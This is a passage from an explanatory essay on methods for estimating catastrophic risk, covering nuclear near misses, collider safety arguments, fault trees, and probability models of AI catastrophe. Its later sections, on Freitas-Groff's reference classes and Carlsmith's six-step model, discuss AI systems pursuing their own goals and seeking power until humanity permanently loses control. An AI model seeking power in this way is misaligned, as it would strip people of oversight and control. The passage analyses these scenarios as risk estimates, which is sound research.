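There were eighteen incidents in the 73 years to 2018, or about one every four years. If one in a hundred such incidents leads to war, the risk is about 0.25% a year, and if one in ten does, it is about 2.5%. The method is weak because nobody knows the probability that an incident leads to war. All eighteen ended without war, so the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on that probability at about 3/18. Multiplying this by the rate of incidents, 18/73 a year, gives 3/73 a year, the same limit the rule gives for 73 years without a war. Counting near misses therefore doesn't change the limit unless someone also knows how likely they were to lead to war.

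People disagree widely about how close past false alarms and crises came to nuclear war. Rethink Priorities noticed that many of the false alarms ended when officers saw that no other system had detected an attack. This may mean that the safeguards work, or that the world was lucky several times. The list of false alarms is probably also incomplete, since governments keep recent incidents secret. Crises are even harder to assess. Hellman, who applies engineering risk analysis to nuclear deterrence, points out that a cooling pump either works or has failed, whereas crises vary by degree and it is often unclear which of two was more dangerous. Kennedy and Bundy had much the same information during the Cuban missile crisis, but their estimates of the risk of war differ by a factor of at least 33. Brookings adds that outsiders hear the public threats but not the private efforts to calm things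 down, which can make a crisis look worse than it was.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) used near misses to estimate the risk of an inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, and their median was 0.9% a year. Rethink Priorities gives the 90% range as 0.02% to 7%, while *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) gives its lower end as 0.001%. The range is wide in both cases, but Rowe and Beard warn against ignoring the risk for that reason, because a range that reaches 7% a year is alarming however low it starts.

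### The reference class problem

All these methods require first deciding which past cases are similar enough to count. Any new case belongs to many classes, each with its own base rate. This is the reference class problem, and it is especially bad for AI because no past case is a close match.

In 2023 Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected comparison classes for AI that outperforms people in general. These are the results for human extinction within 50 years:

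| Comparison class | What stands in for human extinction | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent species | Extinction of other species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Human extinction, never observed | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects | almost 0 to 59% | 2.3% |
| AI systems up to that time | Incidents, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
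| Other extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | Published estimates for each threat | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combines the classes. The estimates for AI taking control of resources that people now hold are higher, between 5% and 60%. An existential catastrophe can happen without extinction, so the table probably understates the risk of one.

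Estimating a base rate within each class also takes judgement, because the same extinctions give different rates depending on which species are counted. About half of all species of large animals died out soon after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant intelligent species, the base rate is 50%. But there are eight species of great ape, and the other seven seem to have caused no such extinctions, so the average per great ape species is about 6%. Averaged over all 450 primate species, it is 0.1%.

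AI most obviously belongs to the class of inventions, so there is a good case for starting with the record of earlier ones. Freitas-Groff cites forecasting research in which people who start from past cases and then adjust do better than those who reason only from the details of the case at hand. People have feared many inventions, and humanity has survived all of them. Those people could also have said that the invention they feared was different from earlier ones. Extinction is also hard to bring about because, as the review *Extinction of the human species* notes, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live.

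Most earlier inventions had no means of killing everyone, so their safe record is weak evidence about one that might. Freitas-Groff also argues that AI could pursue goals of its own, which would make it more dangerous than something that can kill only by accident. Any estimate from the record also depends on a judgment about which inventions were "threatening" and how to count them. With about ten categories of them and no extinctions, a rule much like Laplace's gives a 1/22 (4.5%) chance of extinction in the first ten years after a new threatening invention appears. Counting about 90 separate inventions instead gives 0.5%.

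Even if AI does belong in this class, ten safe categories, like ten safe years, are compatible with a risk of up to 26% for the next one. They are a good reason to doubt that a threatening invention is almost certain to end in extinction, but they don't rule out a one-in-ten chance.

Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis" because each side keeps responding with a reference class that suits it. Freitas-Groff agrees that reference classes should start a discussion, not end it, but thinks that using them at least shows which comparison a person is relying on. People who compare humans facing AI to animals facing humans will get high risk estimates, while those who compare AI to asteroids will get low ones. The disagreement is then about whether AI systems will be agents with goals that conflict with ours, which counting past events cannot resolve.

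### When nobody survives to keep the record

A clean record can also mislead because, if a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because the data depend on somebody being there to collect them. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this bias makes historical estimates of the deadliest risks too low. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of possible histories that no survivor could observe.

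Suppose 1,000 planets each have a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption in a million-year period, and intelligent life has a 10% chance of surviving one. After one period, on average, 500 planets have had no eruption, and intelligent life survives on 50 of the other 500. Of the 550 planets with survivors, only 50, or about 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true risk was 50%, 5.5 times as high.

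The gap between the true risk and the survivors' figure depends on how deadly the event is. If nine in ten planets survived an eruption instead of one in ten, the true risk would be only 1.06 times the survivors' figure. If no planet survived an eruption, the surviving planets would have no eruptions in their records, however high the risk. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should draw no confidence from history about events that would certainly kill everyone.

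Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether such an effect could undermine their bounds on the extinction rate, since a species may need to survive a long time before it can develop science and study its past. In their simplest model, the bounds changed by less than a factor of two. When extinction rates are high, few species develop science, and most of those do so quickly, so they observe a short past. Humanity's past of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence of a low rate, unless it was nearly impossible for humans to develop science much sooner, which the researchers considered implausible.

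Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed, because survival is evidence of safety. If we add another 1,000 planets where the chance of an eruption is only 10% per period, about 389 of them still have survivors after ten periods, compared with two or three of the dangerous ones. So survivors who have not yet looked at their geology already have reason to think that their planet is one of the safer ones.

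Suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is 10% on 1,000 safer planets and 50% on 1,000 dangerous ones, and that a planet's inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. After ten periods, about 39 of the safer planets and one of the dangerous planets have survivors who find traces of exactly one eruption. If eruptions were harmless, the numbers would be 387 and 10, which is about the same ratio, because the 10% chance of survival reduces both groups equally. The survivors can therefore estimate the risk directly from their record, at around one in ten per period. Survival matters when people already know the risk and want to predict their record. If they know it is 50%, they should expect to find traces of 5.5 times fewer eruptions than they would if eruptions were harmless.

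This comparison uses thousands of planets, but there is only one Earth. Thomas answers this objection by imagining a Martian who watches the Earth from a safe distance. She could have seen humanity die out, so humanity's survival is clearly evidence for her that eruptions are rare or mild. A human who knows the same geology has the same evidence, and being human rather than Martian adds no information about volcanoes. Much depends on how the survivors were selected. If a researcher seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet, their age is no evidence that the diet is healthy, but if the researcher picks ten young people who eat it and all of them reach 100, that is good evidence. Thomas thinks humanity's position need not be like the first case, but admits that the answer depends partly on how people should treat their own existence as evidence, which philosophers still dispute.

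The dispute over the anthropic shadow matters little for most new technologies. A nuclear war at any time since 1945 would probably have left people alive to record it, so even the formula of Ćirković and colleagues gives only a small correction. The shortness of the record is a much bigger problem. The dispute matters most for a disaster that would destroy the whole planet. Ćirković and colleagues use the anthropic shadow to attack the argument that particle accelerators must be safe because the Earth has survived billions of years of natural collisions at higher energies. If Thomas is right, that survival is evidence that accelerators are safe.

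## Safety arguments from physics and the chance that they are wrong

Physicists had no past cases to count before the first atomic bomb test or before each new particle collider, so they tried to show from theory that the feared disaster could not happen. Such an argument can support a far lower probability than any record of safe years can, but only if the theory, the assumptions and the arithmetic are all correct.

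### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

In 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, recount that Robert Oppenheimer crossed the country by train that summer to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, who headed the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago. Hans Bethe, the chief theorist at Los Alamos, estimated that the bomb would not produce the necessary temperature or pressure, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The Trinity test went ahead in July 1945. A year later, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote out the safety argument in a secret report.

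They compared how fast hot air gains energy with how fast it loses it. It gains energy when two nitrogen nuclei fuse and break up into magnesium and helium, which releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). It loses energy when its electrons give off X-rays, which escape through the transparent air around it. Where they were unsure, they chose the assumption that made the danger look greater. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they collide hard enough. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter and reached a minimum of about 1.6 at around 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees.

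The narrow margin of 1.6 applies at a temperature that a bomb cannot reach. A nuclear explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees, where the losses are thousands of times larger than the gains. To sustain the reaction, a bomb would also have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius, and Trinity had roughly a hundred-millionth of the energy needed. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. Despite its calculations, the report had acknowledged a "distant probability" that the air could burn in some more complicated way. It called for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

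The 1946 report gave no probability of a catastrophe. The well-known figure of three in a million comes from an interview that Compton gave to the writer Pearl Buck in 1959. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), Compton told her that he would have stopped the test if the risk had been higher than that, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure from the same interview as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Kent, a physicist, found nothing in the 1946 report from which either number could be derived. When he asked Bethe about it through an intermediary, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large". But Compton never corrected the interview, so Kent infers that he considered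 a risk of about that size acceptable in wartime. Some 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three in a million chance of killing everyone comes to about 7,000 expected deaths.

### What people feared from colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how the physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned in print that such a machine might produce "strangelets", lumps of an unfamiliar kind of matter. He added that a disaster was "not plausible", but the press took up the story. Wilczek and three other physicists then reviewed the dangers for the laboratory. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three possible disasters:

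- **A black hole.** A collision might squeeze matter so tightly that it collapses under its own gravity and then swallows the Earth. On a scale where 1 means as strong as the nuclear force, the reviewers put the strength of gravity in a RHIC collision at 10⁻²² or less.
- **Vacuum decay.** Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state, much as very cold water can stay liquid until something disturbs it. A violent enough collision might tip it into a lower state, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.
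- **A strangelet.** Ordinary nuclei consist of up and down quarks, and strange matter also contains strange quarks. A strangelet with a negative charge would attract nuclei and might convert them into more strange matter until nothing was left of the Earth.

Strangelets, small lumps of strange matter, received the most attention. They would be dangerous only if strange matter were more stable than ordinary matter, and if strangelets lasted long enough, had a negative charge, and could be made in a collision. Jaffe and colleagues considered each of these conditions unlikely, and most physicists still agree. The forum post *(Don’t fear) the strangelet* puts the chance that strange matter is the more stable form at 5% and notes that in most calculations strangelets have a positive charge, so they would repel nuclei. Neither RHIC nor its larger successor, the LHC, has produced a detectable strangelet.

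### Cosmic rays as a natural experiment

The reviewers also had evidence from cosmic rays, and this evidence depended less on theories of strange matter. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space that have been hitting the Moon, the stars and each other for billions of years, many of them with more energy than any collider can supply. If such collisions could destroy a world, astronomers should see the results.

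Piet Hut and Martin Rees calculated in 1983 that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had already taken place in the part of the universe from which vacuum decay could have reached the Earth. RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years, so Jaffe and colleagues put the probability of such a disaster below 2 × 10⁻³⁶. For strangelets, they calculated that iron nuclei had struck iron nuclei on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times without destroying the Moon.

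Cosmic rays hitting the Moon reproduce the collider experiment less exactly than they seem to. The debris from such a collision flies on at high speed, and a strangelet might break up before it came to rest. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. A group of physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of those collisions would also produce slow strangelets, which would drift into newly forming stars and make them explode. Astronomers know roughly how many stars explode, which limits how often this could happen.

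*Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent 2000) examined how strangelets could be dangerous despite these limits. For instance, a strangelet might last long enough to do harm on Earth but decay before it reached a star. In the revised version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged this gap in the astronomical evidence, but replied that it does not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely and that basic physics was enough to rule one out.

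The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN raised more concern about black holes. In some theories, space has extra dimensions and gravity becomes so strong at very short distances that the LHC could make microscopic black holes. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), Ellis and colleagues expected any such black hole to evaporate through Hawking radiation before it reached the detector wall. Nobody has observed Hawking radiation from a black hole, so in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Giddings and Mangano asked what would happen if it didn't exist. In some of the theories, a stable black hole would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before it consumed the Earth. In the others, it would grow quickly, but cosmic rays would also have produced black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. Those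 black holes would have destroyed the stars long ago, but astronomers still observe them.

This argument covers the energies of the LHC, up to 14 TeV (trillion electronvolts), and does not automatically apply to a more powerful collider. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (2016) examines a future 100 TeV collider separately because the relevant astronomical evidence changes considerably at higher energies.

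### A limit from the age of the Earth

The Earth's survival is hard to use as evidence because, as with the anthropic shadow, nobody could have observed the alternative. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for evidence without this problem. For strangelets and black holes, they pointed to the other planets, none of which has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and to stars more than twice as old. If Jupiter had turned into a black hole, people on Earth could still have detected its mass from its pull on the other planets.

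Vacuum decay is harder to test in this way, because it would arrive at the speed of light and kill any observers the moment they could first see it. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay strikes any given region of space once every τ years on average, the chance that the region is still intact after t years is e^(−t/τ). If τ were short, few regions would last long, and almost all observers would live on planets that formed early. Tegmark and Bostrom modelled how many habitable planets formed at each date and found that a planet forming as late as the Earth would be less than 5% likely if τ were under 2.5 billion years, and less than 0.1% likely if it were under 1.1 billion.

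Tegmark and Bostrom therefore estimated that such disasters happen naturally at most about once in a billion years. Jaffe and colleagues had suggested that natural events would cause them at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would. Dividing by 1,000 puts the annual risk from colliders at no more than 10⁻¹², which Tegmark and Bostrom called "reassuringly small".

In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent objected that a strangelet can destroy a planet only after the planet exists. A planet that forms late has the same chance of surviving its first five billion years as one that forms early, so the Earth's formation date gives no information about strangelets. Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent for spotting loopholes in the extended version of their paper, which uses the date only for vacuum decay, since that would also have destroyed the region where a later planet was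 going to form. Kent also objected to the factor of 1,000. On the most cautious assumptions in the RHIC review, the factor is only 10, which would raise the limit to 10⁻¹⁰ a year. Claiming 10⁻¹² would require showing that the probability of those assumptions being true is tiny compared with 10⁻¹².

### Kent's question about acceptable risk

Kent's main complaint, in his 2003 paper, was that nobody had said how small the risk needed to be. The reviewers had derived upper limits from the astronomical evidence and described them as reassuring. Kent multiplied each limit by the 6 billion people then alive:

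| Limit for RHIC's ten years of operation | Probability of catastrophe below | Expected deaths at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| CERN group, main result | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, most favourable assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| The same in their first version | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 |

The first version of the RHIC review described even a chance of one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The CERN group wrote that it was safe to run the machine for 500 million years. At the group's own upper limit on the risk, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%. After Kent criticised these statements, Jaffe and colleagues removed theirs from the RHIC review, tightened the limits by a factor of ten and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. The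 leader of the CERN group, Alvaro de Rujula, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

The figures in the table are the most that the astronomical evidence allows, and Kent agrees that the true risk is zero if current theory is correct. De Rujula would be right if anyone took the 120 deaths as a forecast. But the physicists had presented the astronomical evidence as sufficient without the theory, so it is right to examine the worst case that evidence allows. Kent doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. He suggested, by comparison with British rules for nuclear waste, that the risk of killing everyone should be far below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. None of the limits in the table is that low.

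### The chance that the argument is flawed

Michelangelo Mangano, co-author of the LHC black hole study, spoke in a lecture of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The chance that someone has made a mistake is always higher than that. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out how this possibility of error affects risk estimates.

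Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the safety argument is sound. Either the argument is sound or it isn't, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability of two things together is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. This gives

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is sound. A safety report can supply only that number. Suppose it is one in a billion, that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that a catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening if it is. Then

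P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷

The total is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. (Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 for both unknowns and get one in a million.) With the same chance of a flaw, other estimates change as follows:

| Estimate in the report | Total probability | Increase |
|---|---|---|
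| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10 | almost none |
| 1 in a million | 1.1 in a million | 10% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | about 100-fold |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 in 10 million | 10³³-fold |

Once the estimated risk is below about one in 10 million, lowering it further hardly changes the total risk, so more calculation within the same argument helps little unless it also makes a mistake less likely. Fouchier's estimate of 33 billion years had the same weakness, because a small chance that his safeguards would fail outweighed the risk he had calculated.

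Doubt about the arguments raises these totals only because the original estimates are so low, and it would lower an estimate near 100%. For example, if Yampolskiy's 99.99% estimate for AI doom had a one in ten chance of resting on a flawed argument, and the risk in that case were 20%, the total would be about 92%.

### How often scientific arguments fail

The formula depends on two numbers that nobody knows. To estimate one of them, the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues began with retractions. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 1 in 16,000 papers, and a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Most retractions followed honest errors. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher, although physics may be less prone to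 error than medicine.

Ord and colleagues also looked at three separate sources of error. First, a calculation can contain a mistake. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them, and Ord and colleagues thought 1 in 1,000 was a reasonable guess for the chance of a mistake in each simple calculation in a risk study. Second, a model can leave something out. In 1954, the Los Alamos designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected it to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but they had neglected the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Third, the underlying theory can be incomplete. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity was heating it.

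The CERN group's argument about strangelets had around 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the group's limit of 2 in a billion per year. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case had not accounted for the selection effect.

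That last example also shows why the other unknown, P(X|not A), matters so much. The gap in the argument was real, but when Tegmark and Bostrom repaired it, they still concluded that the risk was tiny. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, and a retraction rate measures only how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues calculated that if the LHC's safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, but they had no evidence that it was higher either, so their calculation is a much stronger argument for more checking than for any particular probability of disaster.

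### Does this make everything dangerous?

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not forbid everything, even if no safety argument is certain. Nobody could then completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, but they see no plausible way for it to do so. They therefore consider *not* dropping it just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. A strangelet is different because physicists can describe the steps by which it would destroy the Earth, and nobody has described a similar way for an idle collider to do so.

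The same cancelling may apply to colliders. Kent concedes that a collider has some small chance of leading to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and that this chance need not be smaller than 10⁻¹⁵. When the probability of catastrophe is that low, equally speculative benefits can outweigh the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that this difficulty hardly arises for AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny.

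A new technology can still be judged safe enough under this formula, because a second argument that does not share the first one's weaknesses reduces the chance that both are wrong. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the example above, this reduces the contribution from flawed arguments from one in 10 million to one in 10 billion, and the total returns almost to the report's one in a billion. Giddings and Mangano's study combines arguments in this way. Several theories imply that microscopic black holes evaporate. If they do not, they should at least keep their electric charge, in which case the Earth would have stopped the ones that cosmic rays make, and it has survived them. If they neither evaporate nor keep their charge, the evidence from white dwarfs and neutron stars still applies.

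This only works if the arguments are independent. Kent warns that the astronomical limits on strangelets also rely on theory, so a mistake about strange matter could undermine both the theoretical and the astronomical case. If a flaw in one argument meant a 10% chance of a flaw in the other, both would fail one time in 10,000, and the total would be about one in 90 million, roughly eleven times the report's estimate. A measurement is often a better second check than another calculation. The Oak Ridge experiments tested the 1946 report's assumption about nitrogen, although the United States had already exploded several bombs by then.

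## Breaking a catastrophe into steps

When a disaster requires several parts to fail at once, engineers can estimate its probability from records of how often each part has failed. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment, suited nuclear power stations in the early 1970s because many pumps, valves and switches had failed, although no accident at a station had killed thousands of people. Lipsitch and Inglesby used a simple version when they multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it starts a pandemic. Researchers have since applied the method to AI, where most of the steps have no such records.

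### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from a failure and works backwards to its causes. Suppose a reactor has an emergency cooling system with two pumps, either of which is enough, and one switch that starts them. The cooling fails if both pumps fail or if the switch fails. In the tree, an AND gate joins the two pumps, and an OR gate joins the pair to the switch. If the failures are independent, the gates work like this:

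AND: p₁ × p₂

OR: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

If each pump fails 1 time in 100, both fail 1 time in 10,000. If the switch also fails 1 time in 10,000, the whole system fails about 1 time in 5,000.

An event tree starts from a mishap and works forwards. Suppose a pipe bursts in this reactor once in 1,000 years on average. The first branch is whether the cooling works. If it doesn't, the core melts, and the second branch is whether the containment building holds, which it fails to do 1 time in 10. Multiplying along the branches gives the chance of each outcome per year:

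| Outcome after a pipe bursts | If the pumps fail independently | If one pump failure in ten disables both |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling works | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Core melts, building holds | 1 in 5.6 million | 1 in 940,000 |
| Core melts, radioactivity escapes | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 8.5 million |

In the last column each pump still fails 1 time in 100, but a tenth of those failures have a shared cause, such as a technician who makes the same mistake on both pumps. The chance that both fail is then about 11 times as high, and a release of radioactivity is six times as likely. A shared cause can also affect several branches of the event tree. If one burst pipe in 100 is caused by an earthquake that also wrecks the pumps and cracks the building, radioactivity escapes about once in 100,000 years, 500 times as often as in the first estimate. In Fouchier's virus laboratory,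 an unnoticed infection would have been a shared cause of this kind.

### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

In October 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400). A team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen had used both kinds of tree to estimate how often American reactors would have serious accidents and how much harm these would do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of the two methods. The team put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

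The Reactor Safety Study drew harsh criticism for unsound comparisons with other risks, incomplete data, flawed calculations and too little peer review, according to the American Nuclear Society's history, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. In July 1977 the NRC set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its tasks included clarifying what the study had achieved and assessing other experts' comments on it, according to *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U. S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1979). The group praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". It also complained that the executive summary's "soothing tones" ignored the uncertainty, according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011).

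Lewis explained the main criticism on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. His group had no reason to think that Rasmussen's team had estimated the risk too high or too low, but was sure that the team had greatly understated how uncertain its results were. A contractor's report, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, later compared the group's findings with an earlier review for the electricity industry. It concluded that the average in Rasmussen's study was most likely 12 times too high and the error bars 13 times too narrow.

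The NRC accepted the group's criticism and told its staff to use the method with caution. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent the new policy to Congress on 18 January. On 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. WASH-1400 had identified small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as significant causes of meltdowns, and both occurred there. Official inquiries called for more risk assessment, and the method slowly came back into use.

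The accident is good evidence that Rasmussen's team understood how reactors fail, but much weaker evidence that their probabilities were right. American reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by then, and *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* judged the accident consistent with the study's estimate for such a release of radioactivity. But one accident in 400 reactor-years is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with any rate between about 1 in 16,000 and 1 in 70 per reactor-year. The study's estimate for a meltdown, 1 in 20,000, is just below that range. At that rate, 400 reactor-years had only a 2% chance of producing a meltdown.

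### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known calculation of this kind for AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote in 2021. He estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The systems he had in mind would outperform people at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people and their surroundings. Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

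| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended and very damaging ways | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
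| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his total to about 10%. The health economist Bates, who reviewed such models in the essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, found no published account of which steps Carlsmith had changed. Someone who thinks AI progress since 2021 has made the first two steps certain, and who keeps the other four probabilities the same, would get 9.9%.

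Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI used only two steps, so a reader who disagrees with it has little to examine. Carlsmith's longer chain makes it easier to find the source of a disagreement. Bates asked 42 readers of internet forums that regularly discuss AI risk to assign probabilities to a version of those steps. The 14 who considered themselves experts agreed fairly closely with the whole group on most steps. The main exception was the fifth step, which the experts put at 76% and the whole group at 57%.

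### Do long chains make the answer too low?

Multiplying six moderate probabilities gives a small one. Someone who cautiously answers 50% at every step gets 1.6%. If one step were split in two and they answered 50% to both parts, they would get 0.8%. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks an AI catastrophe is very likely, raised it against Carlsmith's report.

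The multiplication is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. People find this hard to do because the earlier steps are also evidence about the later ones. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI is hard to control. If it is, each of four steps towards disaster has a 90% chance; if it is easy to control, each has a 10% chance. Before anything has happened, each step has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying four of those gives 6%. The correct answer is the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.1⁴, or about 33%. Once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the second step has an 82% chance. As with the pumps, a shared cause makes the whole chain more likely than the product of the separate probabilities.

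A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same disaster. Bates notes that Carlsmith's model in effect follows only one AI system, although containing that system may not help contain the next. If ten systems each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 40%. To account for missing routes, engineers sometimes add a "leak" term, which is the probability that the failure happens in a way the tree doesn't include. If a chain instead lists what must go right to avoid disaster, each uncertain step added raises the estimated risk. With six such steps, each with a 90% chance of going right, the probability of disaster is 47%. Soares has used roughly this form of argument to conclude that the risk is high.

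Other critics think that step-by-step scenarios make a disaster seem too likely, because a detailed story is easy to imagine. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave a higher figure on average, even though its scenario was only one way relations could end. A story about AI can mislead in the same way, particularly if it describes every move by the AI and leaves out what people would do to stop it. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is a partial remedy, because the product can't be higher than the probability of the least likely step.

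Bates also asked survey respondents for the overall probability directly. Their direct answers averaged 23%, while their average answers to the six steps multiplied to 19%. Among self-described experts, the figures were 39% and 30%. Breaking up the question therefore lowered the answer by a fifth to a quarter, a small change compared with the disagreements between people. The survey doesn't show which answer was closer to the truth, but an analyst who asks for both can look for a missing route or a misunderstood step that might explain the gap.

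### The mean and the median of an uncertain product

Bates drew a more radical conclusion from the same survey, with a headline estimate of 1.6%. This is less than a tenth of the 19% from multiplying the average answers. Bates simulated 5,000 chains, picking one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplying the answers together. About half the chains came out below 3%, and about one in twenty came out at 50% or more. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds across these chains, a type of average in which very low probabilities count as heavily as very high ones.

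The four-step example shows how such a gap arises. Suppose that each step again has a probability of either 90% or 10%, with even chances, but that the steps no longer have anything to do with each other. There are 16 equally likely combinations:

| Steps at 10% | Combinations | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 66% |
| One | 4 | 7.3% |
| Two | 6 | 0.8% |
| Three | 4 | 0.09% |
| Four | 1 | 0.01% |

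The median risk across the combinations is 0.8%. The mean is 6.25%, nearly eight times as high, and about two-thirds of it comes from the one combination in which every step is at 90%. A single low probability keeps the product small, however high the others are, because no probability exceeds 100%.

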